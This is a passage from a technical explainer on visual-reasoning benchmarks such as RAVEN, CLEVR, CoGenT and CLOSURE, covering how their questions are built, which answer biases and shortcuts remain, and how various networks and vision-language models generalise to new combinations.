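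A model's score also depends on how researchers train it. CPCNet's designers reported 98.5% on I-RAVEN, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk got 70.4% from it with their own training settings. Some of its low scores on A-I-RAVEN, such as 51.2% for colour, may therefore reflect poor training, and it is fairest to compare them with the 70.4%.

### What failed extrapolation can and cannot show

Extending a rule to new values requires both the rule and some way of representing the values, so a low extrapolation score alone does not show that a network learned a shortcut. Barrett and colleagues note that their extrapolation puzzles have the same abstract structure as their interpolation puzzles, and suggest that WReN may fail to perceive values outside its training data. WReN had trouble with size even in the neutral regime, where it solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles about the number of shapes but only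 26.4% of those about their size.

Basioti, Sahu and colleagues (2025) report in *GenVP* that their network of the same name scored 96.1% on I-RAVEN but 65.5% when the test puzzles used sizes outside the training range. Many of the new shapes were tiny, and the researchers found that the part of the network that reads the image struggled to extract anything from them. New colours lowered scores in the layouts with a large outer shape, which was always white in training. When that shape was grey in the test, GenVP's score in the layout with one inner shape fell from 100% to 33.9%. It still scored 98.2% on new colours in the layout with a single central shape, where colours had varied during training.

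Their most telling test gave the shapes angles the models hadn't seen in training. Angle is only noise in RAVEN, so a network can't use it as a shortcut and loses no useful information by ignoring it. Yet the new angles cut the score of an earlier model, RAISE, from 92.3% to 73.8%. The score of GenVP, which represents relevant and irrelevant properties separately, fell only to 91.7%. Most of RAISE's loss must come from how it represents unfamiliar images, regardless of the rules it had learned.

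Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, changed the representation directly. Their puzzles are analogies ("A is to B as C is to D") made from green squares that vary in size, brightness and position. The solver chooses D from seven options, so guessing is right about 14% of the time. They trained on small, dim squares in the upper left and tested in five further regions, each with squares that were larger, brighter and closer to the lower right than those in the region before. An ordinary network scored 94.8% in the training region, 23.9% in the next one and 16.7% in the furthest.

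They then added a step called temporal context normalization. For each number *z* in the network's representation of a square, the step takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that number over the four squares in the analogy, and replaces *z* with

γ(*z* − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are constants that the network learns. Suppose *z* tracks size, and the four squares have sizes 2, 4, 3 and 5. Before the network applies γ and β, they become about −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. Squares of sizes 30, 32, 31 and 33 become exactly the same four numbers, so an analogy between large squares looks like one the network has already practised.

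With this step and no new training data, the score rose from 23.9% to 77.0% in the region next to the training region and from 16.7% to 61.6% in the furthest region. The calculation alone does not guarantee this improvement, because the part of the network that processes images had not been trained on large squares and might have represented them quite differently. Webb and colleagues found that the normalized networks learned to represent size, brightness and position along roughly straight lines, which continued into the untrained regions.

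This is strong evidence that the form of the representation limits extrapolation, but it doesn't show what the ordinary network had learned. The network may have learned a general rule that failed when its inputs left their usual range. Or it may have memorised which absolute sizes go together, a shortcut that normalization blocks by removing absolute size. Because Webb and colleagues trained each network from scratch, normalization could have changed the rule as well as the representation. The designer also has to choose suitable groups of squares to normalize over. When Webb and colleagues used windows of five squares, which mixed neighbouring problems together, the score in the nearest region was only 41.5%.

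Normalization doesn't always work, either. PoNG uses a version of it, and removing it lowers PoNG's scores by about five points on A/Color and seven on A/Size. But even with normalization, PoNG gets only 19.9% in PGM's extrapolation regime, where a panel can hold many shapes with several rules at once. Testing whether a network can still rank the unseen sizes or shades would separate the two explanations more directly. If it can but still picks the wrong panel, the problem is probably the rule it learned.

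## How CLEVR builds its questions and what still leaks

The answer to every CLEVR question is one of 28 words: yes or no, a number from zero to ten, or a size, colour, shape or material. Solvers have no answer options to compare, which rules out the shortcut that spoiled RAVEN, but the wording of a question can also give away its answer. Johnson and colleagues wanted to avoid the biases of earlier benchmarks, many of which paired photographs with questions written by people. They generated both the pictures and the questions by program, so they could check every question against a complete description of its picture and control how often each answer came up.

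### From a list of objects to a picture

Each scene begins as a list of three to ten objects. The program gives each object a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (shiny metal or matte rubber), one of eight colours and a position on a flat floor. It then works out the spatial relations between every pair of objects and stores the result as a scene graph, with a node for each object and a link for each relation.

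People use words like "behind" loosely, so the designers needed a strict definition. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the floor. One object is behind another if it lies further along that direction, even if it is far off to one side. "Left", "right" and "in front" have similar definitions.

Blender, a 3D graphics program, then draws the scene. The generator shifts the camera and lights slightly each time, keeps at least part of every object visible, and leaves small gaps between objects so that their relative positions are clear. The dataset has 100,000 pictures, 70,000 of them for training. The pictures are kept simple so that the benchmark tests reasoning more than recognition. Knowledge of the world doesn't help, because a CLEVR cube can be any of the eight colours, whereas bananas, for example, are usually yellow.

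### A question is also a program

CLEVR's questions come from 90 question families. Each family has several sentences with blanks, and a matching program with the same blanks. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the guide to the code, gives the example of a family of questions about the size of one object, which is identified by its position relative to another. The blanks are the relation and the size, colour, material and shape of each object. The generator can leave most of these blanks empty, and swaps in synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere".

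Some families have extra rules to prevent questions that contain their own answers. When a question asks for an object's size, its description of that object must leave the size out. Otherwise, the generator could ask for the size of "the big thing left of the sphere". A family that compares two groups must pick groups that differ, which rules out asking whether there are as many spheres as balls.

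The program is a list of simple functions that the computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. Take a question from the start of the report: what size is the cylinder left of the brown metal thing left of the big sphere? Suppose the scene contains these five objects, from left to right:

- A: a small green rubber cylinder
- B: a small brown metal cube
- C: a large blue metal cylinder
- D: a large red rubber sphere
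- E: a large brown metal cube

The program starts from the end of the question, with the big sphere.

| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | A, B, C, D, E |
| filter size: large | C, D, E |
| filter shape: sphere | D |
| unique | D |
| relate: left | A, B, C |
| filter colour: brown | B |
| filter material: metal | B |
| unique | B |
| relate: left | A |
| filter shape: cylinder | A |
| unique | A |
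| query size | small |

"Unique" checks that exactly one object is left and raises an error otherwise. Other functions count a set, check whether it is empty, combine two sets, compare two numbers or attributes, or find everything that shares an attribute with a given object.

Because every question has a program, the designers know which steps it requires. A question's size is the number of functions in its program. This example has a size of 12, and the maximum is 20. The last function determines the question's type, so this is a "query size" question.

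### Filling in the blanks

Most ways of filling in the blanks give bad questions. A question is ill-posed if it refers to "the" object when several fit. In the scene above, "What size is the cylinder left of the sphere?" is ill-posed because A and C both fit. A question is degenerate if part of it is unnecessary. "What colour is the sphere right of the green cylinder?" is degenerate because there is only one sphere, so the solver can ignore the cylinder.

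*VLM-UQBench* (2026) shows how common ill-posed questions can be. It generated 600 new questions from CLEVR scene graphs, 150 of each of four types, and then audited them. Of the 150 questions about spatial relations, 70 referred to an object that was not unique and 24 had more than one correct answer, leaving 56 usable.

Johnson and colleagues generate questions with a depth-first search, which fills in one part of the question at a time and backs up as soon as the scene graph rules out a choice. If the scene has no sphere, for example, the search skips every question that mentions one. Trying every combination and throwing out the bad ones would be impractical, because the size family described above has 139,968 combinations and families with three relations have hundreds of billions.

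Justin Johnson posted an early version of the script on GitHub under the name jcjohnson. It may differ from the version that produced the dataset, but it shows how much work the search saves. When the script needs to describe a single object, it starts from the objects in the scene and lists the descriptions that fit exactly one of them. Each object has at most 15 descriptions, so a five-object scene has at most 75, compared with 324 ways of filling in the blanks.

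Removing degenerate questions matters because models can learn to rely on the extra information. In *Super-CLEVR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this with pictures of vehicles and questions containing different amounts of redundant detail. They trained mDETR, a large network pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs, on questions that included every possible attribute and relation. It scored 90.4% on new questions of the same kind but 66.3% on questions with no redundant detail. Networks that turn the question into steps and carry them out in order lost less than 2% of their accuracy on average when the amount of redundancy changed.

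According to Li and colleagues, CLEVR's own questions contain some redundant attributes but no redundant relations. In the scene above, for example, "big" in "the big sphere" is redundant. Johnson's early script is less strict and lets up to about a tenth of the candidate relations be unnecessary. This may be an advantage, because if every relation were necessary, a question about "the cube behind the cylinder" would reveal that the scene has at least two cubes.

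### Evening out the answers

A set of valid questions can still have lopsided answers. If the answer to most "Are there any...?" questions were "yes", a model could score well by always saying yes. To counter this, Johnson and colleagues use rejection sampling, which discards a new question if its answer is already too common in its question family.

The early script counts how often each answer occurs in each question family. It rejects a question if the count for its answer is more than 1.1 times the second-highest count, or more than five times the median. If a family has 23 questions with the answer "yes" and 20 with "no", the limit is 22, and the script rejects further "yes" questions until there are 21 with "no". It resets the counts every 250 scenes.

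This balancing works well for questions with two possible answers but less well for counting questions, which have 11. The script compares the most common answer only with the runner-up, so zero and one can both become common as long as neither goes far beyond five times the median. High numbers are also hard to produce, because a question with the answer nine needs a scene with at least nine objects, nearly all of which must fit the description. Johnson and colleagues say that their sampling pushes counting answers towards an even spread but does not enforce one. Always giving the most common answer to counting questions is right about 35% of the time, compared with 9% if the answers were evenly spread.

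### What a model can score without the picture

Johnson and colleagues tested how well the questions could still be answered from their wording alone. They trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word, on the questions and answers without the pictures. It did no better than guessing on questions about a single object's attributes. But it got about 60% of existence questions right, compared with 50% for always giving the most frequent answer, and 42% of counting questions, compared with 35%.

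The table gives more precise figures from a later paper, *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017). The attention network, a model from the original study, took the picture as input and could focus on parts of it. The last column shows how people did on a sample of 5,500 questions.

| Question type | Most frequent answer | Question only | Attention network | People |
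|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 50.2% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 96.6% |
| How many? | 34.6% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 86.7% |
| Equal numbers? | 51.4% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| Fewer? | 51.6% | 73.2% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| More? | 50.5% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 91.0% |
| What colour? | 13.4% | 12.2% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Same colour? | 52.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 98.0% |
| All questions | 42.1% | 47.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% |

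The attention network's scores were surpassed the same year, when *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (Perez, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) reported a network that got 97.6% of CLEVR right, more than people did. The question-only scores are still useful because they describe the dataset. A model that never saw the picture got 73.2% of "fewer" questions right, so the attention network's 74.9% is little evidence that it had learned to count and compare.

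### Why longer questions tend to have the answer "no"

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of a question is related to its answer. A longer description fits fewer objects. In a scene of six objects with random attributes, the chance of finding something red is 55%, compared with 23% for a red cube and 6% for a large red metal cube. A solver who can't see the picture should therefore lean towards "no" when the description is long.

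Rejection sampling doesn't remove this clue, because it evens out the answers over a whole family, which contains both short and long questions. Suppose a family has 50 short questions, 30 of them with the answer "yes", and 50 long ones, 30 of them with the answer "no". "Yes" and "no" are equally common overall, but a model that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones gets 60% right, about the same as the question-only model.

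The early script may have made the problem worse. For a simple existence question, it takes the descriptions that fit something in the scene and adds an equal number of random ones, most of which will fit nothing. It fills each attribute in a random description from a list of all that attribute's values plus a blank. Colour has eight values, so it stays blank only one time in nine. Random descriptions include about three attributes on average (2/3 + 8/9 + 2/3 + 3/4). The descriptions that fit something use every combination of an object's attributes, so they include only a little over two on average. If the final script worked the same way, a question that mentioned a colour was more likely to have the answer "no".

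The same clue would help with comparisons. If the question is whether there are more large red metal cubes than spheres, "no" is a good guess. One of the 2016 results supports this explanation. A network given the picture and the average of the question's word vectors did no better than chance on comparisons. Averaging loses word order, so the network could not tell which group had the longer description or which was supposed to be larger.

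*QLEVR* (Li and Søgaard, 2022) had the same problem six years later. Its dataset resembles CLEVR but asks about quantities such as "most", "all but two" and "fewer than a third". Every answer is true or false, and the two are balanced, so always giving the most frequent answer scores 50.0%. Two models that saw only the text still scored 64.6% and 65.8%. Li and Søgaard suggest that more detailed descriptions are more likely to make a statement false.

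MAC, the best model that saw the pictures, scored 66.5%, less than one point above the better text-only model. It had scored 98.9% on CLEVR in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018). The pictures had added almost nothing, but without the text-only scores, 66.5% would look like modest progress on a hard visual task. Balancing the answers separately for each question length would remove this clue, though others might remain.

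### When most of the question doesn't matter

Other shortcuts use the picture. Johnson and colleagues found that a solver can often skip steps and still answer correctly, even when the question is neither ill-posed nor degenerate.

Their example is a scene with three objects: a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" There are two cubes, so the solver needs the cylinder to know which one the question means. But both cubes are brown, so the solver gets the right answer whichever one it picks.

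To measure this, the researchers remove steps from the program and check whether the answer changes. The full program has seven functions: scene, filter cylinder, unique, relate behind, filter cube, unique and query colour. The researchers start with the innermost step and work outwards, each time replacing everything up to that point with the whole scene. A shortened program may refer to several objects, so they let every function work on sets. "Unique" passes on whatever it receives, and "relate behind" finds everything that is behind at least one object in the set.

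- Without "filter cylinder", the program looks for cubes behind anything. The large cube and the cylinder are both behind something, and only one of them is a cube. The answer is still brown.
- Removing the first "unique" changes nothing.
- Without "relate behind", the program finds both cubes. The answer is still brown.
- Without "filter cube", the program finds all three objects. The answer becomes "brown and grey", which is different.

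The shortest program that works is therefore scene, filter cube, unique and query colour. It corresponds to "What color is the cube?", which the researchers call the effective question. This program has a size of four, compared with seven for the original.

Effective questions are probably much shorter for some attributes than for others. Two random cubes have the same colour one time in eight but the same size half the time, so a model that finds the cubes and ignores the rest of the question would do much better on questions about size or material than about colour.

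In the 2016 experiments, accuracy on questions about an object's attributes fell for every model as the question's effective size rose, but had no clear relation to its full size. The long questions that models got right often had a short effective question, so those correct answers were weak evidence that the models could follow a long chain of steps.

This does not prove that the models skipped steps. A model that followed the whole chain would also have more chances to answer wrongly when every step mattered, because fewer of its mistakes would leave the answer unchanged. Effective size measures how much reasoning the right answer requires, so a correct answer is evidence of at least that much reasoning.

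Perez and colleagues found that their 2017 network got about 1.5% of questions wrong when the full program had ten steps or fewer, and about 5.5% when it had 17 or more. But this comparison mixes question types, and many of the longest programs compare two groups of objects, a task on which the network made more errors in general.

### Looking in one half of the picture

Spatial questions allow another shortcut. One CLEVR question asks for the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. Only one purple cube is in the bottom half of that image, which shows the front of the scene, so a solver can find the cube there and ignore the sphere. Johnson and colleagues call this absolute spatial reasoning, because it uses an object's position in the image instead of its position relative to another object.

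"CLEVR: A Diagnostic Dataset for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning" identifies spatial questions that don't require relative position by changing the "relate" function in each question's program. The new version ignores the object it receives and returns everything in the corresponding half of the image, such as the left half for "left of". If the program still gives the right answer, the question doesn't require relative position.

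In the five-object scene, suppose A and B are in the left half of the image. "Left" now means A and B, whatever the starting object. B is the only brown metal thing of the two and A is the only cylinder, so the program still answers "small". If all five objects were in the right half, the left half would be empty and the shortcut would fail.

When the researchers excluded every question that this shortcut could answer, the attention network did significantly worse on questions about attributes. On counting questions, no model beat the one given only the question, and on existence questions, none did better than always giving the most frequent answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean and relied on absolute position instead.

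The results clearly show that the models were bad at relative position, but they are weaker evidence that the models used this particular shortcut. For example, if looking in half of the image gives the wrong answer to every remaining existence question with one relation, a model that always used this shortcut would score 0% on them. The only answers are yes and no, so a score near 50% suggests guessing or a mixture of methods.

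Excluding these questions also changes the test in other ways. The question-only model did better than always giving the most frequent answer on existence questions as a whole, but not on the ones that remain. The exclusion probably also weakened the link between question length and answer, which may explain some of the other models' losses. The remaining questions may also be visually harder, because an object that is to the left of another but still in the right half of the image can be at most half an image away from it.

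### Testing relations in pairs

A more direct test changes the relation and leaves everything else the same. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) ask a model whether one object is to the left or right of another, then swap either the two objects in the picture or their names in the question. Either swap reverses the answer, and the model passes only if it answers both versions correctly.

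Five of the ten vision-language models they tested made no mistakes on simple computer-drawn scenes with two or three objects. *Lost in Space?* (2026) likewise reports that models such as GPT-5 are close to perfect on spatial relations in single photographs, a task models struggled with in 2023. The failures that Johnson and colleagues found in 2016 therefore don't show what current models can do with simple scenes.

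The paired test readily exposes models that give the same answer whatever the scene shows. Two language models that received the scenes as text got 50% of single questions right by nearly always answering "left" or "above". They passed none of the pairs, while a model that guessed at random would pass a quarter of them.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral got 88.9% of single questions about photographs right but passed 78.3% of the pairs with swapped objects. If it had the same accuracy on both pictures and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 79%. The gap shows that the model is unreliable, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut.

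Paired questions can also reveal inconsistencies unrelated to position. Perez and colleagues' network correctly counted two yellow things and two cyan things in one CLEVR picture. It then answered "no" when asked whether there were as many yellow things as cyan things, whether there were more, and whether there were fewer.

CLEVR cannot show whether a model relies on certain cues, because they are too reliable in its scenes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) notes that models judge depth by cues such as height in the image, treating higher objects as further away. Such a cue is often valid, and becomes a shortcut only when the picture contradicts it. In CLEVR, the camera looks down on a flat floor, so an object that is further back touches the floor at a higher point in the image. A model could use this cue to answer every question about "behind" and "in front"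 without learning about depth. To detect this, a designer would have to put some objects on shelves or hang them in the air.

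## Testing CLEVR models on new combinations

By 2018, several networks were answering more than 97% of CLEVR's test questions correctly. An ordinary test set does not show whether a network can handle new combinations, so researchers have separately tested new combinations of features in the objects and new combinations of phrases in the questions.

### Cubes and cylinders swap colours

Johnson and colleagues released a test of the first kind, CLEVR-CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), along with CLEVR. In Condition A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps these two sets of colours. Spheres can have any of the eight colours in both conditions. The researchers trained their models on Condition A and tested them on both.

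The attention network correctly answered 85% of questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the pictures in Condition B are not harder in general. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy on those questions did not fall.

The training pictures explain most of this contrast. In Condition A, shape helps predict colour, because a network that recognises a cube can rule out four of the eight colours. Neither shape nor colour helps predict material. Johnson and colleagues point out that the training pictures included metal cubes and red metal objects, which is enough for a model to recognise the material of a red metal cube.

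The network used more than shape to name colours. If it had guessed the colour from the shape, it would have been right 25% of the time in Condition A and never in Condition B, where the palettes share no colours with the ones it learned. Its score of 51% means it often named a colour it had never seen on that shape. It had probably learned to combine the visible colour with an expectation based on shape, which improves accuracy in training but reduces it when the pairing changes.

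Part of the contrast could also come from the network picking the wrong object. A network that has never seen a red cube may fail to find one, and the object it picks instead will have the right material about half the time but the right colour much less often. The steady scores on spheres count against this as the main cause, since questions about spheres can also require the network to find coloured cubes.

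CoGenT withholds a fixed set of combinations. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations a network is trained on. One of their three sets of scenes resembles CLEVR but has textured surfaces, and contains 192 possible objects, each a different combination of shape, size and material. They kept 20% of these objects for testing and trained on 40,000 pictures containing 80%, 40% or 20% of them. A question-answering network built on DINOv2, a pretrained image network, scored 85.4%, 70.3% and 55.4% on the withheld objects. On familiar objects its accuracy rose as the variety fell, because it had fewer combinations to learn, so a test on familiar objects alone would have ranked the three training sets in reverse order.

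Kapl and colleagues also replaced the pictures with a list of each object's true properties. With these lists, the network answered almost every question about familiar objects correctly. On withheld objects, its accuracy was still almost 100% after training on 80% of the objects, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on only 20%. The network had no images to misread, so this drop in accuracy must come from how it learned to use the properties.

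Describing each object with its own set of numbers, instead of describing small patches of the picture, helped in some cases. It raised the score from 58.8% to 71.1% with a small question-answering network and 40% of the objects in training, but made almost no difference with a larger network and only 20% of the objects.

### Familiar phrases in new places

A network can also depend on where a phrase usually appears in a question. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, noticed that CLEVR uses "same size as", and the matching phrases for colour, shape and material, in only a few kinds of question. A CLEVR question can ask for the colour of the cube that is the same size as the ball, but it never then compares that cube with a third object or joins such a phrase to another with "and" or "or". Spatial phrases such as "left of" do appear in those places.

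Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the spatial phrases in question templates with matching phrases. This gave them seven tests of 3,600 questions each, all about ordinary CLEVR pictures. The questions combine familiar words and reasoning steps in new ways.

They gave the tests to networks with quite different designs:

- FiLM, from Perez and colleagues, has one network that reads the question and another that processes the picture. For each visual feature *x*, the first network produces a multiplier γ and an offset β, and the second uses γ*x* + β instead. The question adjusts how the network processes the picture, but nothing in the design separates one reasoning step from the next.
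- MAC works in a series of steps. At each step it focuses on part of the question, looks at the relevant part of the picture and updates a memory.
- NS-VQA translates the question into a program like the ones behind CLEVR's own questions, and the picture into a list of objects. Ordinary computer code then runs the program on the list.
- A neural module network also translates the question into a program, but it has to learn how to carry out the functions. Each function has its own small network, called a module, and the program determines how the modules connect.

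The table gives an example of each test and the average scores of the first three designs. On CLEVR itself, the same networks scored 97.0% (FiLM), 98.5% (MAC) and 100% (NS-VQA).

| Test | Example | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | Is there a cube the same size as the thing left of the ball? | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Matching inside spatial | Is there a cube behind the cylinder that is the same size as the ball? | 62.0% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
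| Comparison | There is another cube the same size as the ball; is it the same colour as the cylinder? | 66.2% | 65.3% | 96.1% |
| Comparison plus spatial | There is another cube the same size as the ball; is it the same colour as the cylinder behind the block? | 65.8% | 66.2% | 95.4% |
| "And" | What colour is the thing that is left of the ball and the same size as the cube? | 41.4% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
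| "Or" | How many things are balls or cubes the same size as the cylinder? | 34.4% | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| "Or" plus spatial | How many things are balls behind the cube or blocks the same size as the cylinder? | 35.2% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

Bahdanau and colleagues also scored each network on the closest CLEVR-style questions, which have a spatial phrase in place of the test's matching phrase. MAC got at least 91.6% on every set, and NS-VQA got 100%. FiLM got 75.0% on the counterpart to the last test and at least 91% on the others. The low scores in the table therefore come mostly from the new combinations, not from the length or general difficulty of the questions.

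On the "or" tests, FiLM did little better than a model that always gives the same number. The answers are one, two or three in equal proportions, so such a model would be right a third of the time.

NS-VQA's errors are the easiest to trace. Its code runs any correct program, and its perfect score on CLEVR shows that it interprets the pictures well, so the errors must come from incorrect programs. Its training questions never combined "and" or "or" with a matching phrase, and it often failed to write correct programs for questions that did.

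The results also varied widely between training runs. MAC's scores on the "and" test had a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 0.11 on CLEVR. Networks with nearly identical scores on CLEVR can evidently differ greatly in what they have learned.

### Why correct programs were not enough

A module network should be good at new combinations, since a module for "same size" could in principle be used anywhere in a program. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with a 2017 design by Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, which they call Tensor-NMN, and with their own new design, Vector-NMN. They tested each design with programs that a network generated and again with the correct programs.

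| Test | Tensor-NMN, written programs | Tensor-NMN, correct programs | Vector-NMN, written programs | Vector-NMN, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Matching inside spatial | 79.8% | 79.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Comparison | 89.2% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Comparison plus spatial | 89.8% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| "And" | 37.6% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 86.3% |
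| "Or" | 34.1% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 91.5% |
| "Or" plus spatial | 25.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 88.6% |

Even with the correct programs, Tensor-NMN scored 44.8% on the "or" test, compared with 94.4% on the closest CLEVR-style questions. Its modules did not work properly in unfamiliar arrangements.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the signals the modules send each other. In Tensor-NMN, each module passes on a tensor, a large block of numbers with many features for every location in the picture. The modules are trained together, with only the final answer as feedback, so the "same size" module does not have to mark the matching objects in a standard way. It can produce any signal that the modules it usually connects to can learn to use, and in CLEVR it never connects to the "or" module.

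Vector-NMN greatly limits the modules' capacity for private codes of this kind. Each module keeps only the highest value of each feature across the whole picture (max-pooling), so it outputs a short list of numbers. Every module also receives the picture directly, and all of them share the same image-processing weights. With correct programs, Vector-NMN did as well or nearly as well on every test except "and" as it did on CLEVR-style questions.

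The researchers then tested which change mattered. They gave the tensor modules direct access to the picture, and separately built a version of Vector-NMN without max-pooling. Both fell short on the new combinations, which suggests that max-pooling mattered most. The version without pooling is slightly weaker evidence, because it also did worse on CLEVR itself, at 94.8%.

A model with good modules still fails if its program is bad. When Vector-NMN relied on programs from a program generator, its score on the "and" test fell to 32.5%, about the same as NS-VQA, which used the same kind of generator.

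The tensor modules did better in an earlier study. Each question was about whether one object was in a certain position relative to another, and the researchers withheld most pairs of objects from training. Tensor-NMN handled the withheld pairs perfectly when its modules formed a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues do not explain why the results differ, and a modular design may generalize on one benchmark but fail on another.

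### What 36 examples changed

A person who misread an unfamiliar type of question might need only a few examples to correct the mistake. Bahdanau and colleagues gave the networks 36 examples from each test, 252 in all, and mixed them into the roughly 700,000 CLEVR training questions, repeating each one 300 times.

When the examples came with correct programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. Without them, it searched for programs by sampling and reinforcing those that gave the right answer. It then scored above 99% on six tests but only 51.2% on the "and" test, where the right programs were so improbable that it never sampled them.

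MAC has no programs to search for and can adjust gradually to each example. Its score rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" test, but only from 65.3% to 80.7% on the comparison test. It had scored 99.2% on the CLEVR questions closest to the comparison test.

The quick improvement suggests that the networks already had most of the skills they needed. It doesn't show that they learned to recombine phrases in general, because the 36 examples make the tested combinations familiar. A fairer check would give the networks examples from six of the tests and measure their score on the seventh.

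### Building the answer phrase by phrase

In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) got much better results without any extra examples. Their network, Grounded Latent Trees (GLT), computes the meanings of short phrases and combines them to get the meanings of longer ones. For each phrase, it estimates how likely the phrase is to refer to each object in the picture. For example, it can find the objects for "red cube" by keeping those that fit both "red" and "cube".

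GLT is trained without labels showing how to group the words, so its tree of phrases is called latent, or hidden. It tries every way to split a phrase in two and weights the results by how plausible each split seems. It learns these weights from the final answers alone.

GLT scored 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE as a whole. On CLOSURE, MAC scored 72.4%, FiLM 60.1% and NS-VQA 77.2%. Vector-NMN scored 94.4%, slightly below GLT, even when given the correct programs.

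GLT's designers attribute the gain to the fact that the model cannot use the rest of the question while it works on a phrase. When they let each word's representation depend on the whole question, the score on CLOSURE's validation questions fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, while the score on CLEVR barely changed. Scores varied widely between runs, but the average drop is consistent with the Vector-NMN results. In both cases, limiting the information that one part of a network receives from another seems to keep that part from relying on familiar contexts.

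Bogin and colleagues also found a flaw in CLOSURE. In "Is there a cube behind the cylinder that is the same size as the ball?", the phrase "that is the same size as the ball" could describe the cube or the cylinder, but CLOSURE accepts only the cylinder. They rescored the test with such questions to accept either reading, as long as a network used it consistently. The flaw explains little of the overall failure, because MAC averaged 73.8% across the seven original tests and 72.4% when they retrained and rescored it.

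Some of GLT's success comes from knowledge of CLEVR that its designers built in. They gave it functions for the overlap and union of sets, trained its object detector on CLEVR scenes, and chose which half of a phrase to favour based on how CLEVR's sentences are structured. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR pictures, GLT scored 76.2% after further training, while MAC scored 81.5%. One such question is about the most common shape, and answering it requires grouping and counting that no single phrase describes.

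### Vision-language models on the same tests

CLEVR's standard questions are now easy for general-purpose models. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered 97.4% of 500 CLEVR questions correctly before further training. CLEVR has been public since 2016, so the original training data may well have included these questions. After further training on CLEVR, the model's accuracy on questions about photographs rose from 46.8% to 49.4%, a gain of 13 correct answers out of 500 that could easily be chance.

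Amjith used reinforcement learning, now a common way to improve reasoning in these models. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a popular version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The reward usually depends on the final answer and its format, so a right answer reached by a shortcut gets the same reward as one reached by the intended rule.

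In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of training with supervised training, in which the model imitates given answers. They trained the models on CLEVR-Math, a set of arithmetic problems about CLEVR scenes, and tested them on the vehicle scenes of Super-CLEVR. A quarter of the Super-CLEVR problems also mixed addition and subtraction, which the training problems never did. The table shows their results for Qwen2-VL-7B.

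| Further training | CLEVR-Math | Super-CLEVR, familiar problem types | Super-CLEVR, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 54.5% | 4.8% |
| Supervised, answers only | 95.0% | 42.5% | 8.0% |
| Supervised, worked solutions | 87.3% | 45.3% | 33.6% |
| Reinforcement only | 99.4% | 63.6% | 21.2% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement | 95.6% | 56.1% | 35.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the vehicles by nine points for familiar problem types, while training the model to imitate answers lowered it by 12. Both versions scored at least 95% on CLEVR-Math, so the difference was barely visible on the ordinary test. The best model still scored 36 points lower on vehicles than on CLEVR shapes. The results do not show whether it had trouble recognising and counting the vehicles, doing the arithmetic, or both.

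Worked solutions mattered more for the mixed problems. Reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded correct answers to separate additions and subtractions, did not teach a smaller 2B model to combine the two. The model scored 5.2%, no better than after supervised training on answers, compared with 36.8% after training on worked solutions.

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to CLOSURE. They taught models two skills separately: adding up the areas of shapes and finding the shape nearest to a target. They then asked for the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. With text problems, reinforcement learning raised a 3B model's score on the combined task from 49.4% to 93%, while supervised training cut it to 0.6%. With pictures, reinforcement learning got the same model only to 17.4%, and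 a 7B model to 31.2%. The models could combine the skills in text, so much of the difficulty must be in getting the right information from the picture.

### Shortcuts from easy questions

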